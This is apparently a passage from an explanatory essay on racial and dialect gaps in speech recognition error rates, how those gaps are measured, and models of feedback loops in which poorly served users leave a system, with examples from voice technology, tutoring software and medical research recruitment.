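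Market size and cost can therefore explain many of developers' choices, but they don't explain who sets the incentives. The people who decide on contracts, grants and regulations help set them, which gives those people more power than the engineers have. Hiring a more representative team would help most with problems that are cheap to fix once someone notices them. To get expensive problems fixed, a badly served group would need influence over budgets, purchasing rules or the law.

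## Speech recognition: from biased training to unequal usefulness

Premise 4 of the argument is that AI systems are less useful to some groups. Speech recognition is a good test of this premise because researchers can count the software's errors by comparing its transcript with a careful human one.

The standard measure is again the word error rate. For example, the software might transcribe a patient's words "my chest hurts when I cough at night" as "my just really hurts when I coffee night".

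- Substitutions: 2 ("just" for "chest" and "coffee" for "cough")
- Deletions: 1 ("at")
- Insertions: 1 ("really")

word error rate = (2 + 1 + 1) errors / 8 words spoken = 50%

Word error rate counts every error equally, although a doctor reading a transcript needs the word "cough" and can do without "at". It can also penalize harmless changes. If someone stumbles and says "on the on the rise", a transcript that reads "on the rise" counts as having two errors in five words. In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) found that transcripts with more errors were usually further from the speaker's meaning. But according to an automatic measure of meaning, about a third of the passages with error rates above 80% were still at least moderately similar to the original.

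### The 2020 study and the recording problem

The best-known evidence of a racial gap comes from Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*. They tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 White speakers, matching the excerpts by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. Every system made more errors for Black speakers. Microsoft's, the most accurate, had error rates of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for White speakers, while Apple's, the least accurate, had rates of 45% and 23%. The error rate exceeded 50%, which could make a transcript useless, on 23% of the excerpts from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from White speakers.

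To look for the cause, Koenecke and colleagues compared error rates on 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that Black and White speakers of the same gender and similar age had both said. The rates were still about twice as high for the Black speakers in most systems. Vocabulary and grammar cannot explain a gap on identical words, so the systems must have had trouble with pronunciation, rhythm or some other property of the sound. The researchers thought the likely cause was a shortage of Black speakers in the training audio, but the companies' training data was not public.

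Later experiments partly support this explanation. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes further training a system on recordings that a classifier had identified as African American English. This reduced the system's errors on the dialect by 7.7% and the relative gap with mainstream American English by 38.9%, so more data helped, but most of the gap remained.

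Koenecke and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in their 2020 comparison. All the White speakers lived in California, and all the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States. Interviewers had also used cassette tape at one of the three eastern sites, the small town of Princeville, North Carolina.

Li and colleagues found that OpenAI's Whisper, a newer system, got 56% of the words wrong in the Princeville interviews, but only 29% wrong in a documentary in which residents of the same town gave similar interviews to a professional film crew. If sound quality were the only difference, the tape would account for almost half the errors in the Princeville interviews. It probably was not the only difference, since film-makers tend to choose people who speak clearly. The sample from the film was also small, at 316 utterances. The researchers tested no White speakers, so they could not measure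 how large the racial gap would be with equally good recordings.

The tape cannot explain the whole gap, because the Washington, DC, interviews in Koenecke and colleagues' study were digital and still had a median error rate of 31%, compared with 18% and 15% at the two Californian sites. The median rate in Rochester, New York, the third eastern site, was only 20%. A linguist counted features of African American English in a sample of the excerpts and found about 5 per 100 words in Rochester, 9 in Washington and 19 in Princeville. This suggests that the systems had difficulty with the dialect, and that they transcribed Black speakers who used little of it about as accurately as White speakers.

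*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problems of region and recording quality by using consistent, high-quality recordings of long-term Washington State residents reading the same lists of words. The researchers ran the recordings through four commercial systems in 2022. The speakers included members of the Yakama, a Native American people of the region, and Mexican Americans, whom the study labels "ChicanX".

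| Word error rate | Black | White | ChicanX | Yakama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Average | 20% | 15% | 23% | 21% |

The average gap between Black and White speakers is 5 percentage points, much smaller than the 16 points of 2020, and IBM's system has no gap. Word lists contain none of the grammar of conversation and little of its fast, informal pronunciation, so they may understate the problem. Each group also had only four speakers, so one unusual voice could change a group's figure considerably.

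Scott and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to vowels. For example, the systems wrote "cot" when some speakers said "caught". Their error counts give this explanation little support, because the three pronunciation features they counted coincided with only 13 of the 1,854 errors Apple's system made with Black speakers.

Some of the errors may arise after a system has registered the sounds correctly. Speakers of African American English often drop the last consonant of a word such as "test". *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) found that the internal signals of two speech models could be used to tell whether a speaker had dropped the consonant. When one was missing, the signals usually still contained some information about which consonant it was. At least part of the information needed to recognise the word was therefore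 present before the system produced its transcript.

### Nine models and the same sentences

The most thorough recent comparison, *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026), tested nine openly available models on Fair-Speech, a Meta collection of about 26,500 recordings of people in the United States. Speakers from every group read the same sentences, so differences in vocabulary and grammar cannot affect the results.

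The models belong to three generations. The oldest, wav2vec2, converts sound directly into letters. Whisper also learns from transcripts which words tend to follow one another. The other five pass the sound to a language model already trained on large amounts of text. Because such text is mostly in standard written English, Ginjala and colleagues asked whether this newest design would increase racial bias.

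| Model | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Black–White gap (points) | Black–White ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wav2vec2-large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 30.2% | 28.7% | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Whisper-small | 10.5% | 18.6% | 7.6% | 4.6% | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| Whisper-medium | 9.8% | 12.4% | 6.2% | 3.8% | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 5.6% | 3.3% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 3.0% | 11.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 8.0 | 3.7 |
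| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.9% | 2.8% | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 4.9% | 11.7% | 3.8% | 3.4% | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 10.0% | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.3% | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 5.5% | 6.1% | 4.5 | 1.6 |

All nine models had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any of the six other groups in the study. The difference between Black and White speakers was statistically significant in every model except Whisper-large-v3. But the researchers calculated their margins of error as if every recording were independent. Recordings by the same person tend to resemble each other, so the true margins are probably wider.

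Asian and Hispanic speakers each had lower error rates than White speakers in six of the nine models. This counts against the idea that speech recognition works best for the majority.

Broad ethnic labels can also hide a group that speech recognition serves badly. Whisper-large-v3 had an error rate of only 3.3% for Asian speakers in Fair-Speech. In another collection, its error rate was 19.0% for people with Indian accents and 7.5% for people with US accents. Half of its errors with Indian accents were inserted words. Sometimes it repeated a phrase many times, and in one case it turned "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens". A few such errors can greatly raise the average, so 19.0% is a rough estimate.

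Income seems unlikely to explain the gap between Black and White speakers. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had an error rate of 4.2% for speakers who described their socioeconomic status as low, 5.7% for the middle group and 3.4% for the affluent. These differences are smaller than the racial gap, and the error rate does not rise or fall steadily with status.

Ginjala and colleagues concluded that the new language models had not increased racial bias, and that a system's design mattered more for fairness than the size of its language model. The Black–White ratios are consistent with the conclusion about design. Among models with about two billion parameters, the ratio was 3.0 for Qwen and 1.3 for Granite. Making the models larger changed the ratio less, lowering it for Qwen and raising it for Granite.

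They examined one design choice, how much a system compresses the sound before passing it to the language model. In one pair of models, the model with less compression had smaller differences between accents but larger differences between ethnic groups. The two models also learned from different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of design.

Recording quality can still differ too, because people reading the same sentence may use different phones or be in noisier rooms. People reading aloud also do not use the grammar of African American English unless it is in the text, so the results may not hold for conversation.

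### When the gap shrinks and the ratio grows

Whether the newer systems are fairer depends on how one measures the gap. From wav2vec2 to Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the absolute gap between Black and White speakers' error rates fell from 15.3 to 5.7 percentage points. But the ratio of their error rates rose from 1.6 to 3.0, because errors fell by 89% for White speakers and by 80% for Black speakers.

For a Black user choosing a note-taking program, the gap between Black and White speakers' error rates matters less than her own error rate. She would do better with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which has an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers, than with Whisper-large-v3, at 10.2%, even though Whisper's error rates for Black and White speakers are almost equal. A small gap can mean that a system works badly for everyone. When Ginjala and colleagues deleted 30% of the sound from the recordings, the ratio of the worst-served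 group's error rate to the best-served group's fell in every model, because all groups now had high error rates.

The ratio is more useful to a regulator or a large customer who wants to know how a developer's improvements are distributed among groups. A ratio of 3.0 means an error is three times as likely for one group as for another, which suggests the developer has solved problems for one group that it has not solved for the other. But ratios are misleading when errors are very rare. Error rates of 0.1% and 0.5% have a ratio of 5, yet they differ by only four words in a thousand.

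The ratio also depends on whether one counts wrong words or right words. If inserted words are ignored, wav2vec2 got about 1.26 times as many words right for White speakers as for Black speakers, and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B got about 1.06 times as many, so the relative gap shrank by this measure.

Premise 4 is about usefulness, which need not follow either gap. In the earlier example, two clerks each dictated 1,000 words a day, saved 20 minutes of typing and spent six seconds on each correction. At wav2vec2's error rates, corrections would take the White clerk 26 minutes and the Black clerk 42, so both would be better off typing. With Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the White clerk would save about 17 minutes a day after corrections and the Black clerk about 11.5. The better system helps both clerks, but it also creates a difference in benefit that did not exist with wav2vec2.

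The effect is stronger when a single error ruins the result. Suppose a ten-word voice command works only if the software gets every word right, and each word has the same independent chance of error.

- wav2vec2: 0.737^10 = 5% of commands work for White speakers, and 0.584^10 = 0.5% for Black speakers
- Qwen3-ASR-1.7B: 0.972^10 = 75% work for White speakers, and 0.915^10 = 41% for Black speakers

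The gap in word errors shrinks by almost 10 points, while the gap in working commands grows from about 4 points to 34. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult sentences, so more commands would work than calculated here, and the gap in working commands could be smaller. Still, a developer can truthfully report a shrinking gap in word errors while the product becomes more unequal in use.

The absolute gap does not always shrink with newer systems, either. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, it compared a standard US or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, though 16 systems are too few to rule out a slow improvement in the others. Most of the minority accents belonged to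 people who learned English as a second language, so the result does not directly concern African American English.

Metzger and colleagues also reviewed how developers had tested these systems and found that only 12 of 61 evaluations used data chosen partly for its range of accents. A developer who tests mainly standard accents can easily miss a loss for other speakers, like the one the average hid in the pruning experiments.

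### What users do about the errors

Error rates do not measure the effort people make to be understood. In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) asked 30 Black users of voice technology to keep a diary for two weeks. Twenty-eight said they changed the way they spoke so the software would understand them, and 23 felt frustrated when it failed. Some did the task by hand instead. One woman, after correcting a message she had dictated, said she might as well have typed it.

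These figures do not apply to Black users in general, because the researchers chose only people who already believed the errors were due to how they spoke. For *This Wasn't Made for Me*, a larger and less selective survey, Liang and Wassink (2026) asked 215 speakers of under-represented dialects in four parts of the United States what they did when voice technology failed.

| Response to errors | Atlanta (86 people) | Gulf Coast (61) | Miami Beach (43) | Tucson (25) |
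| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat themselves | 87% | 75% | 84% | 84% |
| Stop using the technology | 48% | 36% | 56% | 80% |
| Imitate the voice assistant | 16% | 26% | 47% | 28% |
| Ask someone else to do it | 10% | 21% | 37% | 36% |

The participants in Atlanta were mostly Black, and those in Tucson were mostly Native American. The Gulf Coast group included Black and French Creole speakers, and the Miami Beach group included Hispanic and Black Caribbean speakers. In Atlanta, 58% of participants said they changed their speech or switched to another variety of English.

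Liang and Wassink interpret "stop using the technology" as giving it up completely. But all the participants said they used voice technology regularly, so many may have meant that they gave up on a particular task or device. This matters for the feedback argument because someone who types one message and tries voice again the next day still supplies the developer with data.

Neither study included a comparison group of White users, who also repeat themselves when software fails. The studies show how people respond when software serves them poorly, but not how much more often they have to do so than White users do. Participants' accounts suggest that the effort can go beyond repetition. One person on the Gulf Coast told Liang and Wassink, "I put on my white voice when I use it." A speaker in Atlanta reported feeling inadequate in their own first language.

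When users change how they speak, a system can also look fairer than it is. If a Black user switches to mainstream American English and the software then recognizes her words, the developer's records show a success but not the effort it took.

Many participants still wanted the technology to work. Three-quarters were willing to give voice samples to improve it, and 63% said they would pay for a service that understood diverse dialects better. People often say they would pay more than they actually do, but the answers suggest that low demand alone does not explain the poor service.

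### Errors in medicine and at work

Transcription errors matter more when other people rely on the transcript. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) studied conversations between nurses and home-care patients in New York City. Nurses leave up to half of the risk factors they discuss out of the medical record, so software could use such conversations to identify patients at risk. All the patients wore the same kind of microphone, which reduces differences in recording quality.

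Amazon's general transcription system had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients. Its medical system's rates were slightly higher, at 54% and 37%. Whisper's rates were 75% and 72%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 860 utterances came from only five Black and five White patients, so the gaps in Amazon's systems may partly reflect individual voices.

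A higher overall error rate did not mean more errors of every kind. Amazon's systems made more mistakes with names, including the names of medicines, for White patients than for Black patients, although the recordings contained only 21 medical names. The general system's transcripts exaggerated the amount of emotional language more for Black patients than for White patients. The same system could therefore affect a nurse checking a prescription differently from a program detecting signs of depression. Zolnoori and colleagues did not examine whether any patient received worse care as a result.

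The clearest evidence that speech recognition errors have practical consequences comes from education. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied software that assesses tutors by classifying what they say in lesson transcripts. In human transcripts, the quality of Black tutors' teaching talk was higher than that of White tutors. This advantage did not appear when the software used automatic transcripts, because speech recognition made more errors with Black tutors, which made the classifier's judgments of their teaching less accurate. Further training on Black speech reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

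In this case, the absolute error rate is a poor guide to the harm. A tutor competing for a promotion could lose out even if the software transcribed most of her words correctly, provided it transcribed her colleagues' words better. Speaking more carefully might help, but if she sees only her final score, she can't tell that the transcript was wrong.

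## How a gap can feed itself when poorly served users leave

Premise 5 is that poor service to a group shapes the next round of data and design. This could happen through retention, the share of users who keep using a system from one period to the next. If a speech recogniser makes three times as many errors for Black speakers as for White speakers, a larger share of Black speakers may stop using it. A developer that retrains the system on its users' recordings then has fewer recordings of Black speakers, and the next version may serve them even worse.

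Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. For each group:

users next period = (users now × retention) + newcomers

The higher a group's error rate, the smaller the share of its users who stay. In every period, the developer retrains the system to minimize average loss over the remaining users, so a group that has shrunk has less influence on the next version.

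### A worked example

The simplest assumption is that retention equals 1 minus the error rate, so that a group with an error rate of 10% loses 10% of its users each period. A group stops growing or shrinking when as many people leave as arrive:

long-run users = newcomers ÷ error rate

In an invented example, 800 users from the majority and 200 from the minority join each period. The system's error rate is 10% for the majority and 30% for the minority.

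| Period | Majority users | Minority users | Minority share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 800 | 200 | 20.0% |
| 1 | 1,520 | 340 | 18.3% |
| 5 | 3,748 | 588 | 13.6% |
| 10 | 5,490 | 653 | 10.6% |
| Long run | 8,000 | 667 | 7.7% |

The minority supplies 20% of newcomers but ends up as 7.7% of users because minority users leave sooner. The error rates have not changed yet, so there is no feedback until the developer retrains the system on this user base. Suppose retraining lowers the majority's error rate to 8% and raises the minority's to 40%.

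- Majority: 800 ÷ 0.08 = 10,000 users
- Minority: 200 ÷ 0.40 = 500 users
- Minority share: 500 ÷ 10,500 = 4.8%

The gap in error rates has grown from 20 to 32 percentage points, and it is self-reinforcing because the original gap helped cause the increase. The gap levels off if a system retrained on data that is 4.8% minority again has error rates of 8% and 40%. Newcomers also keep the minority share of users from falling below about 2%, because 200 minority users would still try the system each period even if it failed them every time.

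That floor exists only because newcomers keep arriving at the same rate however badly the system serves their group. If people joined because existing users recommended the product, a group with 4.8% of the users would bring in about 4.8% of the newcomers. With the same unequal error rates, its share would keep falling towards zero.

### When an equal start does not last

The worked example began with unequal error rates, but Hashimoto and colleagues showed that a gap can also develop between two groups that start with the same number of users and the same error rate.

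Random variation will sooner or later give one group slightly more users. The retrained model then suits that group slightly better, so its members stay longer and the others leave faster. Newcomers arrive in equal numbers from each group, which dilutes the difference. The equal state is stable if newcomers dilute the difference faster than retraining widens it. Otherwise it is unstable, and even a tiny difference grows.

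For groups of equal size and equal loss, Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the equal state is unstable whenever

effect of the user mix on the groups' losses > (number of groups × share of users leaving) ÷ (sensitivity of retention to loss)

The left side is large when a small change in who uses the system makes the model much better for one group and much worse for another. The right side is small when few users leave each period but retention responds strongly to loss.

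Their simplest case is a program that must choose a single number for everyone. The ideal number is −1 for everyone in one group and 1 for everyone in the other, and a user's loss is the square of the distance from their ideal. If the groups are the same size, minimizing the average loss gives the mean, 0, and everyone has a loss of 1. The fraction of users who stay is e^(−loss), or about 37%.

- Left side: at 0, the two groups' losses change at rates of 2 and −2 as the chosen number moves, and the second derivative of the loss is 2. This gives (2² + 2²) ÷ 2 = 4.
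- Right side: (2 × 0.632) ÷ 0.368 = about 3.4.

Since 4 is greater than 3.4, the equal state is unstable. (The paper prints the second derivative as 1/2, which is its inverse, but the result of 4 is correct.)

A small difference in group size can grow from one period to the next. Suppose one group has 10 users more than its equal share and the other has 10 fewer. If the model did not change, about 3.7 of that surplus would remain in the next period. But the model shifts towards the larger group, which keeps about 7.4 more of its members as a result, so the surplus grows to about 11. As this repeats, the chosen number approaches the larger group's ideal. That group's loss falls to almost nothing and hardly any of its members leave, while the other group consists mostly of newcomers.

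The gap can shrink when users leave faster. If retention in this case were e^(−2 × loss), only 14% of users would stay each period, and the surplus of 10 would shrink to about 7. Most users would be newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers, so the equal state would be stable. A gap can therefore reinforce itself only if users stay long enough for differences to build up.

Some kinds of model cannot be stable. If the loss is the plain distance from the ideal, training to minimize the average loss chooses the median. One extra user in either group then moves the chosen number all the way to that group's ideal. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that no pattern of retention can prevent this.

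### Training for the worst-served users

Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a remedy called distributionally robust optimisation, a training method that protects the users a model serves worst. The developer first chooses the smallest group the method should protect, for example 20% of users. The training program then reweights the examples to make the model's loss as high as possible, within a limit set by that choice, and adjusts the model to reduce this worst-case loss.

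In practice, robust training ignores every example whose loss is below a threshold and squares the amount by which each other loss exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.3, losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 count as 0, 0.01 and 0.36. The third example therefore counts 36 times as much as the second, compared with 2.25 times as much in average-loss training.

Robust training doesn't need information about anyone's race or dialect, which developers often lack. In a simulation with two groups that began with equal numbers and similar accuracy, training to minimize average loss became unstable on most runs, and one group rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds. Robust training kept accuracy at about 80%.

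A method that works without group labels may also protect the wrong examples. A recording with the wrong transcript has a high loss, just like a recording in a dialect that the model has not learned. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that robust training can treat noise or deliberate sabotage as a minority group. This could be a serious problem for African American English, since many of the documents that classifiers label as the dialect are keyword lists or imitations. Hashimoto and colleagues also advise against using the method for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, where the people it protects may not be those who have suffered discrimination.

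### The autocomplete experiment

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the idea on a program that suggests the next word as someone types. They used five training sets of 366,361 tweets each, in which a dialect classifier had labeled 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 90% of the tweets as African American English. From each set, they built one version of the program with average-loss training and one with robust training.

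Crowdworkers then used one of the ten versions to retype ten tweets, all in the same dialect. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the program. Fifty workers tested each combination of version and dialect, which produced 1,000 responses.

The researchers used these answers to estimate how retention depends on the mixture of training tweets, then put the estimates into their model to simulate changes over time. With robust training, median satisfaction among minority users rose from 3.7 to 4.0 and their retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Satisfaction and retention fell slightly for users of mainstream English. With 200 newcomers per period, retention of 0.7 would lead to 667 users in the long run (200 ÷ 0.3), while retention of 0.85 would lead to 1,333 (200 ÷ 0.15).

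This is evidence that the training method can help, but only weak evidence that the loop exists. The researchers assigned workers a dialect that may not have been their own. Workers' comments suggested that they particularly valued help with slang, and someone copying unfamiliar slang may need that help more than someone who uses it every day. The workers also only said whether they would keep using the program, and they might have acted differently. No version of the program learned from users who had stayed with an earlier version, because the researchers considered a live experiment too expensive.

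### Fairness rules that fail to stop departure

Developers often try to make a system fair by equalising some statistic between groups. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues applied four such rules in a similar retention model and found that three of them could let a gap in user numbers grow (*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, 2019).

The system gives each person a score and accepts everyone above a cut-off. If a developer chose a separate cut-off for each group to minimise that group's errors, the size of the groups would not matter. But some rules link the cut-offs. The simplest uses the same cut-off for everyone, while others require the system to accept the same proportion of each group or to have equal rates of false alarms. The developer must then compromise between the cut-offs that would suit each group best, and the larger group has more influence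 on the compromise. If users leave because of errors, the smaller group shrinks and loses still more influence.

A hypothetical health app shows how a system can satisfy such a rule and still drive people away. In each of two groups, 20 of every 100 people are ill, and the app advises 20 of every 100 to have a test. In group A, 18 of the 20 people it sends for a test are ill, so it makes 4 errors by missing 2 ill people and sending 2 healthy ones. In group B, only 10 of the 20 are ill, so it makes 20 errors. The app recommends tests at the same rate in both groups, but its error rate is five times as high in group B.

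Zhang and colleagues derived the ratio at which the groups' numbers settle:

users in A ÷ users in B = (newcomers in A ÷ newcomers in B) × (departure rate in B ÷ departure rate in A)

If equal numbers from each group join the health app and each group's departure rate equals its error rate, group A will eventually have five times as many users as group B. In some of the researchers' simulations, a group became a small minority even though more of the new users came from it.

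The remaining rule requires equal error rates. When users leave because of errors, this rule keeps each group's share of users equal to its share of newcomers. But if the system cannot be made as accurate for the worse-served group as for others, a developer can satisfy the rule only by making the system less accurate for everyone else.

Equal error rates would not help if people left for another reason, such as having their loan applications rejected. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026), a study of platforms that match people with one another, similarly argues that a rule giving users fair exposure to possible matches improves retention only if the exposure it requires happens to be what keeps users on the platform.

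Zhang and colleagues also considered people who adapt to a system that serves them badly, as many Black users of voice technology do when they change how they speak. Under certain conditions, adaptation made the gap in numbers grow faster, probably because people who adapt cause fewer errors near the cut-off, so the developer has less reason to keep the cut-off where it suits those people. The researchers had no records of real users leaving, so this result, like the rest of the study, depends on assumptions about how people behave.

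### Loops that reduce a bias

Losing users is only one way a system's decisions can affect its later data. Pagan and colleagues identified five types of feedback loop and simulated each on an online platform with 1,000 users in two groups. The platform predicted which users would be interested in a certain video and recommended it to them.

| Type of loop | What the recommendation changes | Result of the simulation |
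| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | Who stays on the platform | Group 2 shrank from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | What users are interested in | The two groups' interests moved far apart |
| Feature | What the platform records about a user | The platform stopped underestimating group 2's interest |
| Model | Which users' reactions enter the training data | Predictions soon became accurate for group 1, but took much longer for group 2 |
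| Outcome | How likely a user is to click | The platform overestimated group 1's interest and underestimated group 2's |

The sampling loop is the kind Hashimoto and colleagues studied. In Pagan and colleagues' version, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to belong to whichever group was already larger. Group 2 began with less interest in the video on average, and its share settled at 8.9% instead of falling to zero.

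The feature loop, by contrast, reduced bias. At the start, both groups were equally interested in the video, but the platform's records understated group 2's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each new observation of what users liked corrected the records a little, until the bias was gone. Engineers call a loop that counteracts a disturbance a balancing loop, and one that magnifies it a reinforcing loop.

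Some users of a transcription product could correct its errors while others give up on it. Corrections show the developer what the software got wrong, and training on them would reduce the error. Users who leave without correcting anything don't provide this data. Whether poor service closes or widens a gap may therefore depend on how many people correct errors before they leave, and on whether the developer uses the corrections.

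### Recruitment for medical research

A similar loop may exist for patients, not just customers. In the Institute for Healthcare Policy & Innovation's *Health care artificial intelligence gets biased data creating unequal care*, Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, describes a cycle of exclusion in medical research. Bias leads researchers to recruit too few minority patients, and those patients become less engaged with research. Staff then come to see them as uninterested, which makes the next round of recruitment worse. Price studied these cycles with Ana Bracic and Shawneequa Callier. Weir (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine may increase exclusion*, explains that their theory centres on people mistaking a group's response to discrimination for part of the group's nature.

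Medical AI can then learn from the unrepresentative data. If it gives minority patients poor recommendations and they resist following them, their reactions become data for the next version. Price doubts that such systems will improve just by learning from more data, and thinks they need deliberate study and effort.

Price's account of recruitment draws on *Respecting Autonomy And Enabling Diversity* (Spector-Bagdady, Tang and colleagues, 2021), which traced how the people in Michigan Medicine's collection of genetic samples and health records came to differ from the medical center's 1.2 million adult patients. Recruiters used English-only materials and approached people who were having blood drawn before surgery. Of the 95,206 eligible patients, 67,687 agreed to take part. Black patients declined almost twice as often as White patients (47.6% compared with 26.4%), and Asian patients declined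 at about the same rate as Black patients.

Refusals were only part of the problem, because the eligibility rules had already excluded many minority patients. The raw figures partly hide this because the center lacked usable race records for many of its patients but had them for most surgical patients. Among people recorded as White, Black or Asian, Black people were about 8.9% of all patients, 7.3% of those eligible and 5.3% of those who enrolled. The eligibility rules therefore account for nearly half of the drop. Changing the rules would be a simpler remedy than restoring trust, and it would work even if no cycle existed.

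The Michigan study compared stages of recruitment over a single period, so it could not show whether refusals in one year led to weaker recruitment in the next. Other studies also cast doubt on the idea that Black patients are generally unwilling to take part. *Are Racial and Ethnic Minorities Less Willing to Participate in Health Research?* reviewed 20 studies covering the decisions of more than 70,000 people. In the three studies that involved only interviews or other non-treatment research, 82.2% of Black and 83.5% of White people agreed to take part. Medscape's *Most Cancer Patients Would Join a Clinical Trial If Offered the Chance* reports that 58.4% of Black and 55.1% of White patients joined a cancer trial when offered a place. Neither difference was statistically significant.

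The racial gap in research participation seems to depend on the type of research. *Engagement and Retention in Precision Public Health* describes two trials of a health program based on genetic testing, in which Black patients were 19% less likely than White patients to consent. Among those who consented, Black patients were 16% less likely to complete the test. In the surveys reported in *Racial Climate on Willingness to Participate in Clinical Research*, 58% of Black and 65% of White respondents were willing to join a study that required them to take medicine.

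*Promoting Diversity through an Understanding of Barriers and Drivers* reports that between 2015 and 2023, the share of people who said they would be very willing to join a clinical trial rose from 45% to 59% among Black respondents and from 40% to 50% among White respondents. If the cycle were strengthening across medicine as a whole, Black people's willingness should have fallen. People may overstate their willingness in a survey, but this is unlikely to explain why it rose more among Black respondents.

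These findings are evidence against the part of the cycle in which patients become less engaged, but they are compatible with staff misjudging them. If Black patients accept as often as White patients when asked, a recruiter who assumes Black patients are uninterested and doesn't ask them will cause the shortage that seems to confirm the assumption.

### Whether developers learn from the users who remain

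The retention model assumes that a system learns from its current users. This is realistic for recommender systems, which choose what music, videos or products to show people. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), a study of how large technology companies approach fairness, explains that these systems base new recommendations on people's reactions to past ones. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes disadvantaged groups receiving steadily worse recommendations as a result.

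Chatbots depend less on their users for training data. Developers can train on conversations and ratings, but a language model learns most of its English from text that other people wrote. If every Black user left a chatbot, the web pages in an existing corpus such as C4 would stay the same. Recordings that a developer has already bought to train a speech recogniser would also stay the same if users left. Users leaving therefore creates no feedback loop through these sources of data.

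The loss of these users could still influence design, because developers often set priorities by the average error rate across their users. In the earlier example of a team choosing between two projects, the project that helped the minority reduced the average error rate more only if the minority made up over 6.25% of users. A fall in the minority's share from 7.7% to 4.8% would change the team's choice, even if the team never trained on any user's data.

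The model also assumes that a system gets worse for a group when the group's *share* of the data shrinks. In the worked example, the minority's share fell from 20% to 7.7%, but its *number* of users rose from 200 to 667. Whether this helps or harms the minority depends on how far the groups' needs conflict. If the system has to use one number for everyone, only shares matter. A system large enough to learn both groups' patterns may improve for the minority as its examples accumulate, however fast the majority grows.

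A theorem in *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) supports this distinction. It concerns a recommender system that serves one group with popular tastes and another with niche tastes. If the system can easily tell the groups apart, it eventually retains both, whatever their proportions. If they are hard to tell apart, the niche group tends to drop out when the popular group's share of users is above a threshold. In one simulation, where the threshold was 35%, the niche group left when half of the users had popular tastes and stayed when a quarter did.

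Large language models and speech recognisers are probably closer to the case where one model can serve both groups, since some recent models already recognise the grammar of African American English well. But the pruning experiments suggest that conflict between serving the two groups can return when developers shrink a model.

### Whether poorly served users leave

People cannot leave a system that others use on them, so the retention loop cannot operate. The patients whom the hospital algorithm ranked by cost did not choose it and probably did not know about it. A tutor whose employer uses software to assess lessons can avoid it only by changing jobs. The harm may be greater in such cases because the person has no way to opt out.

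The same is true of a product with no good substitute. If 10% of each group left every period regardless of errors, the majority in the worked example would settle at 8,000 users and the minority at 2,000. The minority would then make up 20% of users, the same as its share of newcomers, but would still face an error rate of 30%. The gap would persist without reinforcing itself, and the developer could not detect it from data on who stays.

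Evidence that poorly served users leave is mixed. Many participants in Liang and Wassink's survey said they stopped using voice technology when it failed, yet all of them still used it regularly. Black adults in the United States use chatbots about as much as White adults do, which suggests that they have not abandoned chatbots in large numbers. They could still have given up particular products or particular uses, such as dictation.

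When people have alternatives, leaving may be good for them. If a Black user switches to a speech recogniser that understands her better, the first company's data becomes less representative and the second company's becomes more so. The first product may then get worse for Black speakers while the digital divide narrows. Leaving widens the divide only if people switch to something worse, switch to nothing, or find the same weakness in every company's product.

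### Whether anyone has seen the loop

The closest evidence from a real product comes from Shashidhar and colleagues' study of about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. They classified people as niche or popular music listeners if at least 70% of their interactions were with that type of music, and counted them as having left after 30 days without activity. Close to half of the niche music listeners left, compared with a quarter of the popular music listeners. People who left tended to choose items further down the list of recommendations, which suggests that the service was worse at predicting what they wanted.

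These groups differ in taste, not race, and niche listeners may have left for other reasons, such as finding their music elsewhere. The records show that the groups left at unequal rates, but the researchers did not observe the service getting worse for those who remained. That part of the loop comes from a simulation. The researchers fitted their model to the records and ran it for 100,000 further steps, during which the niche group dropped out.

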